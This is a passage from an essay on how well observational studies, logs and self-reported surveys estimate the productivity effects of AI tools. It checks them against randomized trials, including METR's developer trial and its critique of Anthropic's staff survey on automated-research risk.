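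Mexico's PROGRESA programme for poor families belongs to the last kind. Officials decided eligibility by scoring each household's material circumstances. In the trial's control group, 48% of children aged 13 to 16 were in school, compared with 58% of the poor children in a national survey. Adjusting for the variables that made up the eligibility score brought the survey figure down to 48%. Adjusting only for variables that most surveys include, such as age, sex and the household head's education, removed little of the gap.

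The review may be too generous to observational methods. It attributes both failures to weak observational studies, and its criticisms are detailed and mostly convincing. But the reviewers already knew which studies had failed. A reviewer who looks for flaws after seeing the results will probably find more in the failures, and can then conclude that good observational studies succeed. The meta-analysis is less open to this objection because it sorts studies by features that anyone can check.

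### Regression discontinuity

A regression discontinuity study uses a rule that gives treatment to people on one side of a cutoff. For example, a university might send everyone who scores below 60 on an entrance test to a remedial course. Students who scored 59 are much like students who scored 60, but only the first group takes the course. The researcher fits one curve to the later results of students below the cutoff and another to the results of those above it, and the jump between the curves at 60 is the estimated effect. Students don't choose whether to take the course, so their motivation doesn't bias the estimate, as long as they can't adjust their scores to land on the side they prefer.

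Chaplin, Cook and colleagues combined 15 within-study comparisons of this method in *The Internal and External Validity of the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2018). The average bias was below 0.01 SD. When they used the other studies to reduce the noise in each study's estimate, much as the Bayesian model above does, all 15 estimates fell within 0.07 SD of the trial results. Without that step the estimates were more scattered, and those are the relevant ones for a reader who has one study and no related ones to combine it with.

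Regression discontinuity estimates can depend heavily on how the curve is fitted, as they did for Kentucky's job-training programme. The state used a score that predicted long-term unemployment to decide who had to take part, and randomly assigned people whose scores were close to the cutoff. The trial estimated a gain of about $1,350 in annual earnings. Regression discontinuity, using data on nearly 55,000 people, gave about $1,350 with one method of fitting the curve and $715 with another. In an interview about the meta-analysis, Chaplin advised particular caution with samples below 1,100 and with curves whose shape the researcher assumes in advance. He also pointed out that researchers may be tempted to pick the curve that gives the result they expect, and that this is less likely when their estimate will be checked against a trial. Regression discontinuity may therefore be less accurate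 in ordinary use than in these 15 comparisons.

In a blog post, Gelman (2018) compared the study's findings with Dehejia and Wahba's success with matching, and argued that regression discontinuity works well in carefully chosen settings. When its assumptions fail, he wrote, it is little more than a crude adjustment of observational data. Even when they hold, the estimate applies only to people near the cutoff. The remedial course might help a student who scored 59, just below the cutoff, and do nothing for one who scored 30.

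### Comparative interrupted time series

When no cutoff exists, a long record of the outcome can help. A comparative interrupted time series extends each group's past trend to predict what would have happened next, then compares how far the treated and untreated groups depart from the predictions.

Suppose a team finishes 40, 42, 44 and 46 tasks in four successive months, then 53 in its first month with AI. That is 5 more than the 48 expected from its earlier trend. A second team, which doesn't use AI, finishes 30, 31, 32 and 33 tasks, then 36, which is 2 more than the 34 expected from its trend. The estimated effect of AI is therefore 5 − 2 = 3 tasks. A simple difference-in-differences instead compares each team's last month with its earlier average. That gives (53 − 43) − (36 − 31.5) = 5.5 tasks, because it treats the first team's already faster growth as an effect of AI.

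Coopersmith, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Internal and External Validity of the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design*, combined 12 studies of that design, ten with randomized benchmarks and two with regression discontinuity benchmarks. The estimated average bias was between −0.01 and 0.042 SD, and the bias was under 0.10 SD in all but one study. Sims, Anders and Zieger (2022), in *The Internal Validity of the School-Level Comparative Interrupted Time Series Design*, added four programmes in English schools and found an average bias of 0.03 SD. That figure uses the SD of school averages, which vary less than pupils' scores, and is equivalent to 0.01 SD of pupils' scores.

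The averages are more informative than any one of the four results, because even the most precise of the trials had a standard error of 0.10 in school units. Sims and colleagues also describe three earlier comparisons. In two of them, past results followed a stable trend, and the estimates came within 0.02 SD of the trial's. In the third, the estimate was far off because past results fluctuated. In another set of three, the average errors were 0.05 to 0.08 SD and depended heavily on how the researchers modelled the trend.

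### The same features in data about AI

For AI at work, the pretest is each person's output before adoption. Software developers leave unusually good records of their output. *The Impact of Generative AI on Collaborative Open-Source Software Development* (2024) combined project activity on GitHub, a site where developers share code, from January 2021 to December 2022 with GitHub's data on which projects' developers used Copilot. The records cover the 17 months before Copilot's public release in June 2022. But some people had Copilot through a preview that began in June 2021, so for them only the first five months are a true pretest. Treating all 17 months as the pretest would include months when they already had the tool, which would make its effect look smaller.

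The pretest also has to measure the same thing as the outcome. A maths test measures much the same thing before and after a tutoring programme, but a count of lines of code may not after developers adopt AI. An assistant can produce long code with little effort, so the count would rise even if the developer achieved nothing more. Finished features, or defects found later, are better measures if the records include them. Output also probably varies more from month to month than test scores do, which makes a short pretest less reliable. And people may adopt AI because their work is about to change, for instance when a new project begins, so the month just before adoption can be a poor guide to what their output would have been without AI.

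A local comparison group would consist of colleagues in the same team or codebase, who have the same managers, deadlines and code review standards. By contrast, comparing users of the Copilot preview with everyone else on GitHub would largely compare different kinds of developers. According to *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025), the preview's users were probably mostly Microsoft and GitHub employees, along with volunteers who maintained popular projects.

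Close colleagues affect each other's work, which schools in the same district mostly don't, and this can bias a comparison between them. If one developer uses AI to write twice as much code, her teammate may spend his week reviewing it, and his own output falls. Comparing the two would then exaggerate the benefit of AI. If she shares what she learns from using AI and his output rises, the comparison would understate the benefit. A similar team in the same firm that hasn't received AI licences yet may be a better comparison group, even though it is slightly less local.

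The most useful covariates are likely to be skill, task type, workload and earlier use of similar tools. Skill matters because less experienced developers were quicker to adopt Copilot in the field experiments mentioned earlier. Task type matters because people turn to AI for the work it does well, so a comparison of tasks done with and without it may just compare easy tasks with hard ones. A heavy workload can push people to try AI and also change how much they finish. Earlier tool use is a rough sign of enthusiasm and shows whether someone's "before" period was free of AI.

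Researchers should measure all four before adoption. AI can change which tasks people take on and how busy they are, so adjusting for workload measured after adoption could remove part of the effect. If AI lets a developer take on twice as many tickets, comparing her with colleagues who take on the same number would hide that gain. Before choosing the covariates, it would also help to ask people why they did or didn't adopt AI.

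Cutoffs and time series can be used to study AI as well. GitHub used an eligibility threshold to decide which open-source maintainers could get Copilot through one of its programmes, and researchers have compared developers on either side of it. Their results apply to maintainers near the threshold, who may have little in common with a new graduate at a bank. A firm that gives licences to one department at a time, and has monthly records from well before the first rollout, could run a comparative interrupted time series. This requires an accurate forecast of what output would have been without AI, which will be least reliable for teams whose output was already erratic or whose members had been using chatbots on their own.

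## Do very large logs and records make up for missing randomization?

AI companies hold far more detailed records than LaLonde had. A chatbot provider can store the time and text of every conversation for millions of people over many months. A larger sample doesn't remove selection bias, so it can produce a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Detail could help more, because every extra fact in a log is a possible covariate. Researchers in online advertising and medicine have tested how much detail helps by comparing estimates from enormous datasets with the results of randomized trials.

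### Facebook's advertising experiments

When an advertiser runs a trial on Facebook, Facebook randomly divides the target audience into a test group, which may see the ad, and a control group, which never does. Some people in the test group don't see the ad because they don't visit Facebook during the campaign or because other ads win the auctions for space on their pages. Without a control group, an advertiser would have to compare the people who saw the ad with the people who didn't. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues made that comparison for 15 American campaigns, with about 500 million observations in total, and checked the results against the control groups.

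In one retailer's campaign, the trial found a lift of 73%, meaning that people who saw the ad bought 73% more often than they would have without it. Simply comparing them with people who didn't see the ad would put the lift at about 216%, because they were 3.2 times as likely to buy. (The paper gives 316%, apparently because it reports the ratio instead of the increase.) The researchers then used five methods to adjust for age, sex, neighbourhood, Facebook activity and many other variables, and got estimates between 37% and 100%. One estimate was 74%, but without the trial nobody could have known which to trust.

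The observational estimates were much less accurate for other campaigns. In one, the trial found a lift of 2.4%, and the closest observational estimate was 1,306%. Facebook had shown that ad to only 6.6% of the test group, and the researchers suspect that its system had picked the people most likely to buy. Another campaign also had a lift of 2.4% in the trial, but the same five methods gave −12% to −14%, which would mean that the ad put people off. In seven of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three, and most were too high.

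In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the test on 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 facts about each user. They used a form of propensity-score matching and a newer method, double machine learning. Double machine learning trains one model to predict who will see the ad and another to predict who will buy, and uses both to correct the comparison.

| Outcome | Median lift, trials | Median lift, matching | Median lift, machine learning | Median error, machine learning (percentage points) |
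|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 173% | 83% | 115 |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 176% | 58% | 103 |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 64% | 24% | 57 |

The machine-learning estimate differed significantly from the trial's for about three-quarters of the 1,673 outcomes. It was usually closer to the trial's estimate than a raw comparison of people who did and didn't see the ad, but it still typically overstated the ad campaign's effect several times over.

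The covariates even included a pretest, which was up to a month of each user's earlier purchases from the advertiser. As with the women in LaLonde's data, a pretest fails when the treated people were about to change anyway, and Facebook's system targets people who are about to buy. It updates its predictions throughout a campaign, but most of the researchers' data came from the Sunday before the campaign began. Someone who starts shopping for a sofa on Wednesday may look like everybody else in Sunday's data. People who spend more time online are also more likely to see an ad, and they buy more online.

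Gordon and colleagues therefore call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Ad platforms don't usually record what went into each auction, so no method can adjust for it. A study they cite by Tunuguntla, who bought ads through a purpose-built bidding system, kept the details of every bid, and matched a trial's result, gives this diagnosis some support. But that is only one success, and a large platform would find it hard to copy, because storing the same details for billions of auctions a day would cost so much that running trials is often cheaper.

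### When records of past behaviour were enough

Another test on Facebook came out much better. People often share a link after a friend has, but friends have similar tastes, so some would have shared it anyway. Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, used an experiment in which Facebook hid a random selection of friends' posts. People who saw a post shared the same link 0.130% of the time, compared with 0.019% when Facebook hid it, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. The researchers then replaced the randomized control group with 677 million cases in which a user hadn't come across a friend's post.

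| Covariates | How many times as likely to share | Excess over the trial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and sex | about 22 | 231% |
| Those, plus general activity on Facebook | 20.0 | 195% |
| Those, plus past sharing from the same website | 8.8 | 29% |
| Those, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 7.4 | under 10% |

Most of the reduction in bias came from one relevant variable, the number of links from the same website that the user had shared in the past six months. Adjusting for it and the basic covariates removed 91% of the bias. Adding thousands of further variables raised the total to 97%, and the remaining difference from the trial was not statistically significant.

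The raw comparison's error looks much smaller in percentage points than the 320% suggests. The raw comparison gave an increase in sharing of 0.126 percentage points and the trial gave 0.111, a difference of only 13%. People rarely share a link that no friend has shown them, so selection has little room to distort the absolute difference. In the first set of advertising studies, estimates were similarly better for visits to pages that few people would find without the ad. This suggests that observational estimates of absolute gains from AI may be more reliable for things people almost never manage without it.

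The two Facebook tests probably differ because different things determined exposure. Whether someone saw a friend's post depended largely on who their friends were and what those friends liked, and past sharing is a good measure of tastes that friends have in common. Whether someone saw an ad depended on an auction decided by a few predictions and bids, which changed throughout the campaign, and five thousand facts about each person couldn't substitute for that data.

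Adjusting for past behaviour only helps when there is past behaviour on record. For the websites that had been least popular before the experiment, every set of covariates left about the same large bias, because hardly anyone had shared links from them. Studies of AI face the same problem. An analyst can adjust for a programmer's years of past work, but someone who builds a first app with a chatbot has no earlier apps on record.

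### Medical records and the hormone therapy dispute

Medicine has a longer history of checking its records against trials. In 2000 Kjell Benson and Arthur Hartz compared observational studies with randomized trials of 19 treatments. The observational result fell outside the trials' 95% interval for only two treatments. This was encouraging, but a small trial has a wide interval, so even a badly biased estimate can fall inside it.

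Later reviews also found little difference on average, but a lot of disagreement about particular treatments. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews and found "extreme" differences in 43% of comparisons. In 18%, the observational and randomized estimates pointed in opposite directions and the difference between them was statistically significant. Observational studies may also match trials more closely when researchers already know the trial results. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Hemkens and colleagues that avoided this problem by including only observational studies published before the matching trials. Those studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality.

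The best-known disagreement, mentioned earlier, is over hormone replacement therapy after menopause. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* reports that a 1998 summary of observational studies put the risk of coronary heart disease among women on combined hormones at 0.66 times that of other women. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo, and in 2002 it reported that the risk was 1.29 times as high with hormones as with the placebo (95% interval 1.02 to 1.63).

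Part of the explanation is that women in the trials were older and, as *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* found, had more existing illness. The review also found that the effects varied with when women began treatment. In addition, many observational studies compared women who were already taking hormones with women who weren't. If the danger is greatest soon after starting, that comparison misses women who had a heart attack in the first months and stopped.

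In 2008 Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the records of the large study of nurses as if they came from a trial, comparing women who started hormones with women who didn't and following both groups from that point. Heart disease was 1.42 times as common among starters as among non-starters in the first two years, and 0.96 times as common over the whole period. Neither difference was statistically significant. They concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the nurses' study had disagreed with the actual randomized trial.

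Timing and population probably account for much of the disagreement, but the evidence doesn't show that they account for all of it. *Effect of Hormone Replacement Therapy on Cardiovascular Outcomes* attributes the disagreement "at least partially" to differences between the women and doesn't rule out diet and lifestyle as other causes. *Assessing observational studies of medical treatments* mentions an observational study whose results were similar to the trials' after adjusting for socioeconomic status, which suggests that ordinary selection bias also played a part.

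### Writing down the trial first

Hernán's reanalysis uses target trial emulation. The researcher writes down the trial she would have run if she could: who may enter, which treatments it compares, when follow-up starts and ends, and what outcome it measures. She then copies this design as closely as the records allow and adjusts for differences between the groups. Writing the trial down fixes the estimand before any analysis. It also exposes mistakes that nobody could make in a real trial, where treatment begins at a known moment.

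One such mistake is immortal time bias. Suppose a study counts patients as treated if they start a drug within a year of diagnosis. A patient who starts in month ten must have survived for ten months, while one who died in month two before starting counts as untreated. The drug will appear to prolong life even if it does nothing. Wang and colleagues describe a Swedish study that emulated a trial of when to begin dialysis and got a result consistent with the trial's. When the researchers analysed the same data with traditional methods that introduced this kind of bias, the direction of the association reversed.

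RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded largely by the US Food and Drug Administration, tested emulation on 32 drug trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports the results. (This is Shirley Wang, not the Wang of the review above.) The team used three databases of American insurance claims and registered a protocol for each emulation before looking at how outcomes differed between treatments. They compared people who had just started one drug with people who had just started another, and matched them on more than 100 characteristics.

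| | All 32 trials | 16 copied closely | Other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between trial and database estimates | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same conclusion about statistical significance | 75% | 94% | 56% |
| Database estimate inside the trial's 95% interval | 66% | 88% | 50% |
| Difference small enough to be chance | 75% | 88% | 69% |

These results come from favourable cases, because the team chose trials that looked possible to copy with insurance data. It also divided the copies into close and less close ones after the fact. A high correlation doesn't rule out bias either, because it would be just as high if every database estimate were too favourable by the same proportion. But the pattern also appeared in a broader sample. Wang and colleagues collected 106 emulations, 29 of them from RCT-DUPLICATE, and found a correlation of 0.58 overall and 0.83 among the 62 closest copies.

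When a copy failed to match its trial, there was often a specific reason. In the SAVOR-TIMI diabetes trial, the drug made no difference to the risk of serious heart problems compared with a placebo. Insurance records contain no placebo patients, so the team used people on an older, cheaper drug instead, and the new drug seemed to cut the risk by 19%. *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2026) suggests this happened because the records had poor data on socioeconomic status. Richer patients are more likely to get expensive drugs and also tend to be healthier.

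Some disagreements had little to do with selection. The IMPACT trial tested a three-drug inhaler for chronic lung disease, and 38% of its patients were already taking that combination. For some of them, random assignment meant losing a drug that had been working. The trial therefore partly measured the effect of taking a drug away, which ordinary prescribing records couldn't reproduce. There were fewer flare-ups with three drugs in the trial (a ratio of 0.85) but more in the database (1.13).

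The team also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running, so it did not have the benefit of hindsight. Six had reported by April 2026, and four of the predictions differed from the trial results by no more than chance could explain. For a trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide, the raw records gave a ratio of 0.54, adjustment moved it to 0.85, and the trial found 0.86. Another of the four is weaker evidence, because that trial stopped early and its interval, from 0.59 to 2.79, would have included almost any prediction. In one of the two misses, even an emulation with good data that the team had classed as close got the direction of the effect right but the size wrong. It compared two anticoagulants and predicted a ratio of 0.67, while the trial found 0.44.

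### What AI logs would have to record

Most AI logs record in detail what happened after someone opened the tool. The work on advertising suggests that they would also need to record why the person opened it. A company could ask users for their reason when they start, or link the log to the circumstances just beforehand, such as a failed test, a new assignment or a deadline the next morning. Sometimes software controls exposure instead. If a coding assistant shows a suggestion only when a model predicts that the developer will accept it, the company needs to store that prediction at the time. Otherwise, like the researchers at Facebook, it will have thousands of facts about each user but no record of what determined exposure.

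The analysis should include everyone from the day they first get access. Suppose a firm gives 100 people an AI assistant. With it, 60 of them complete 2 more tasks a week, while the other 40 complete one fewer and stop using it after a month. A study of the people still using it a year later would find a gain of 2 tasks a week. Counting all 100 gives an average gain of (60 × 2 − 40 × 1) ÷ 100 = 0.8 tasks a week in the first month, and 1.2 after that, when the 40 are back at their old output. If the firm gives the assistant to similar people next month, it should expect the first-month gain of 0.8 tasks a week.

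It can be hard to tell from records when someone first used a drug or a chatbot. Insurance claims don't show drugs that patients receive in hospital, so trials that began treatment there were difficult to replicate with claims data. A company's logs have a similar gap if its staff were already using a chatbot on their own phones. Someone who appears to be a new user may have had a year of practice, which is another reason to ask about earlier use.

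The choice of comparison group matters as much as it did for SAVOR-TIMI. Students who open an AI tutor are better compared with students who, at the same point in the same assignment, asked a human tutor or opened a worked solution than with students who sought no help. Both groups wanted help, so differences in their reasons for seeking it bias the comparison less. The estimate then measures only what AI adds over another source of help. That is probably the more useful number for a college that already offers tutoring, but it could greatly understate the AI's effect for a student with no other help.

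## How accurate are people's own estimates of what AI does for them?

The observational studies described so far compare treated people with untreated people. Surveys can instead ask users how much AI helped them, without a comparison group. To check those answers, researchers need a trial whose participants also estimate the effect. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025.

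### METR's trial with experienced developers

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

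Because the developers listed their tasks before the random assignment, AI couldn't inflate the results by splitting one job into several. The forecasts also gave a measure of each task's difficulty, which went into this equation:

log(time taken) = α + β × (1 if AI allowed, 0 if not) + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

The percentage change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Adjusting for the forecasts reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

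| | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecasts before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimates after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

The developers' later estimates differed from the measured effect by 39 percentage points. That gap matters more here than the slowdown itself, which is out of date because AI coding tools have improved so much since early 2025. The developers had just done nearly half of their tasks without AI, so they had a better basis for comparison than most survey respondents have, but they still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

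### Could the trial be wrong instead?

The trial had some faults, but they don't explain the gap. Developers used AI on 3 of the 54 recorded tasks where it was forbidden, and didn't use it on about a sixth of the recorded tasks where it was allowed. Both faults would usually make any effect look smaller, so they are unlikely to have created a slowdown. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, and 24% among those who used similar editors with and without AI.

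Developers who relied heavily on AI may have declined to take part, which would limit who the slowdown applies to but wouldn't explain why participants misjudged it. Sampling error doesn't explain the misjudgment either, because even if the true slowdown were only 2%, the bottom of the interval, participants' average estimate would still be 22 points too favourable.

The developers might also have been estimating something different. Some said AI led them to do more on a task than they otherwise would have. A developer who compared the actual time with how long the larger job would have taken by hand could honestly report a speedup. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, although this could be chance, and longer code may not do more. But those who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that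 extra work caused the slowdown. With 16 developers, neither comparison is conclusive.

### Why people misjudge the effect

Respondents have to imagine the outcome without AI, and a mistake there carries straight into the estimated effect:

error in the estimated effect = error about the outcome with AI − error about the outcome without AI

Suppose a developer takes 100 minutes to finish a task with AI. If AI increased the time by 19%, the task would have taken about 84 minutes without it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would have taken 125 minutes without AI, which is too high by about half.

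The developers seem to have timed their work accurately. On the tasks with usable recordings, their reported times showed a slowdown of 24%, and the length of the recordings showed 25%. The trial's main result also relies on reported times. But the developers misjudged the overall effect, probably because they misjudged how long the work would have taken without AI, though some may have answered from a general impression instead of their own notes.

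Matching and local comparison groups can reduce selection bias but not this error, because the survey has no comparison group. Asking more people doesn't help either if most of them err in the same direction.

Prior expectations probably explain part of the error. The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and later estimated that it had saved 20%, so they hardly changed their minds after using it. The outside experts, who had not used the tools on these projects, were even more optimistic, although METR offered to pay them for accuracy.

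People may also mistake ease for speed. One developer said working with AI "felt like less effort", and 69% of the developers kept using Cursor after the study. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, measured time and effort separately. They asked 401 people to predict how long short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medallists, and had 836 others do the tasks, either alone or with GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were off by about 3 seconds on average, while those for working with AI were 58 seconds too short. AI made no overall difference to the time taken, although it saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks. It reduced reported effort by 0.61 points on a seven-point scale.

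But the people who made the predictions hadn't done the tasks, so a feeling of ease during the work can't have misled them. Their mistake looks more like the one the developers made in their forecasts than the one they made in their later estimates. Experience with AI may not correct it, since frequent users' predictions were no more accurate than other people's.

Another possible cause is that people forget the time they spend managing AI. In interviews for *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), system administrators described doing a lot of work to make AI's output usable, which went largely unnoticed when anyone judged their productivity. METR's recordings allow a rough test of this explanation. On AI-allowed tasks, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. Tasks took 1.19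 times as long with AI, so if developers had forgotten all of that time, the tasks would still have seemed to take about 1.04 times as long (1.19 × 0.87). Forgetting those two activities is therefore not enough to explain a reported speedup.

The administrators had also begun to judge their manual work against the pace they were used to with AI. This probably didn't affect METR's developers much, because fewer than half had used Cursor before the trial. It could be a larger problem in surveys of people who have worked with AI every day for a year or more and no longer remember their pace without it well.

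### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents how much more value they produced with AI, since it can speed up tasks that were hardly worth doing. The median answers to those questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

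METR estimated the value gain in several ways. One question asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to hire. METR designed a third question, about the fraction of the value, to produce answers that matched those to the first, but the answers differed noticeably. Some respondents may not have had a definite number in mind until they were asked.

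Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, but they may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less.

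METR looked closely at seven people who had estimated their gain at ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could find public output from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. It thought AI agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it doubted that the value of the work had grown as much as the quantity.

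Looking back, respondents put their gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR notes that this is consistent with its trial, in which developers forecast a 24% time saving, equivalent to working 1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 1.3 times as fast. But those developers were actually slower with AI, so the match shows that the two groups had similar beliefs about early-2025 AI and provides no evidence that the beliefs were right.

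METR wrote that it knew of only one study, its own trial, that had collected survey and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. Nobody seems to have published another since. The experiment by Yu and colleagues comes close, but one group made the predictions and another did the tasks. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on AI coding assistants, found that perceived effects were positive more often than objectively measured ones. That fits with people overestimating AI's benefits, but the review can't show by how much, because it compares studies of different people, tools and outcomes.

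### The dispute over Anthropic's staff survey

AI companies also use surveys to judge whether their models could automate AI research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) called the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". It relied heavily on a survey of 16 technical staff, partly because Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best model at the time, did too well on other tests for Anthropic to rule much out. On one of those tests, the model scored 0.613. Anthropic would have ruled out that the model could match an entry-level researcher if it had scored below 0.6.

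The survey asked whether, with better tools built around it, the model could replace such a researcher within three months. According to Anthropic, none of the 16 respondents thought this was more likely than not. Their estimates of how much AI raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argued that the survey couldn't support such a strong conclusion. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

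The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Staff read at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

Five of the 16 at first gave an answer above the lowest. Anthropic contacted them and reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It found no sign of strong pressure, but warned that employees might feel pushed towards low-risk answers. Even without pressure, contacting only those five could skew the result, because some of the other 11 may have misread the question in the opposite direction.

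One of the five never directly answered the question as Anthropic meant it. In its original review, METR criticised Anthropic for counting this as a "no". METR dropped the point from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the other criticisms. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any field of research.

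METR also cited its 2025 trial as a reason to doubt that Anthropic's staff were well calibrated. This objection is less damaging than the others, because if the staff overestimate AI as the developers in the trial did, the model is less useful than they think, which supports the company's conclusion. But guessing what a model could do with better tools is a different task from judging how much it has already helped, and the trial doesn't show whether people guess too high or too low.

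Later surveys at Anthropic had a more basic problem, because it was unclear what a productivity gain meant. The company reported a fourfold gain from its next major model, Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this could mean several things. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, or that AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The author guessed that the gain in the second sense was only about 1.55 times, so an employee could truthfully report either figure depending on how they understood the question.

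### What surveys can still do

Surveys are cheap, and companies can use them to study models that nobody outside the company has used. Surveys can also cover which tasks people hand over to AI, what they have stopped checking, and what they would give up to keep using AI. Randomized trials are also getting harder to run. METR's late-2025 trial produced an unreliable result, mainly because many developers refused to work without AI (METR, 2026).

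Self-estimates can be useful for ranking tasks even when they are wrong about the size of the effect. In the early-2025 trial, developers showed no slowdown on the tasks where they expected AI to save the most time (a third or more), and the greatest slowdown on those where they expected it to save the least. A company could use such estimates to decide where to try AI first.

Surveys can also track change, as long as people's errors stay the same. If everyone always overstates their gain by half, the ratio between one year's answers and the next is still correct. In METR's 2026 survey, the median gain in value rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026, an increase of about 50%. But respondents gave both figures at the same time, so the first depends on their memory of how useful AI was a year earlier. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would avoid relying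 on memory.

Repeated surveys can misrepresent how AI's usefulness changes over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) reports the answers of 95 developers who were surveyed twice. Of those who first rated their productivity "somewhat better" with AI, 85% gave the same answer again, compared with 65% of those who first said "much better". People who start at the top of a scale can only stay there or move down, so the survey can't record any further improvement. The errors in people's estimates can also change. If METR's staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the trial, publicity about such findings could lower other people's estimates too, even if AI's usefulness hadn't changed.

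For future surveys, METR recommends defining the quantity more carefully and asking managers or productivity researchers, who might give more grounded answers than individual workers. The first suggestion is sensible. The second needs testing, since the outside experts in METR's trial made less accurate estimates than the developers. But managers see their own team's results, which those experts did not, and may also notice problems that a worker doesn't. *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while code review time and bugs per developer grew several times faster. A developer on such a team might describe her own gain correctly but know little about the extra work for her reviewers.

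### Can the 39-point gap be subtracted from other surveys?

It is tempting to treat the gap in METR's trial as a correction and apply it to later surveys. The first difficulty is that the answer depends on the scale. The developers thought that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when the true figure was 1.19. The correction could be to add 0.39 to the reported time ratio, or to multiply that ratio by 1.19 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.49. Both are exactly right for the trial, but they disagree elsewhere:

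| Reported speed with AI | Corrected by adding 0.39 | Corrected by multiplying by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x (METR's trial) | 0.84x | 0.84x |
| 2x | 1.1x | 1.3x |
| 3x (METR's 2026 survey) | 1.4x | 2.0x |
| 10x | 2.0x | 6.7x |

Adding 0.39 gives absurd results for large gains. Someone whose work took no time with AI would get a corrected speed of only about 2.6x. Multiplying avoids this problem, but one trial isn't enough to show that people's errors are proportional to the size of the effect.

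The gap is also imprecise. The trial's interval alone is consistent with a gap of 22 to 59 points, and the developers' reports add further uncertainty. The estimate comes from one group of experts using early-2025 tools on code they knew well. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) points out that measured effects in randomized trials vary considerably with the setting, the tool and the experiment's design. The gap would stay the same only if people's beliefs changed by the same amount as those effects.

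Later surveys often measure something different from METR's trial, which fixed the tasks in advance. A worker answering in 2026 may be thinking of projects she would never have started without AI. Correcting for self-report error also doesn't account for people who didn't respond to the survey. Some respondents have heard of METR's trial and already lowered their estimates, so correcting those estimates would adjust for the same error twice.

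Developers in METR's trial reported an average speedup of about 1.25x when AI was slowing them down, so a survey answer of that size is weak evidence that AI helped at all. An answer of 3x is stronger evidence. If AI had no effect, respondents would have to be overestimating how long their work would take without it by a factor of three, whereas METR's developers were wrong by a factor of about one and a half.

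## What do time savings estimated from AI transcripts measure?

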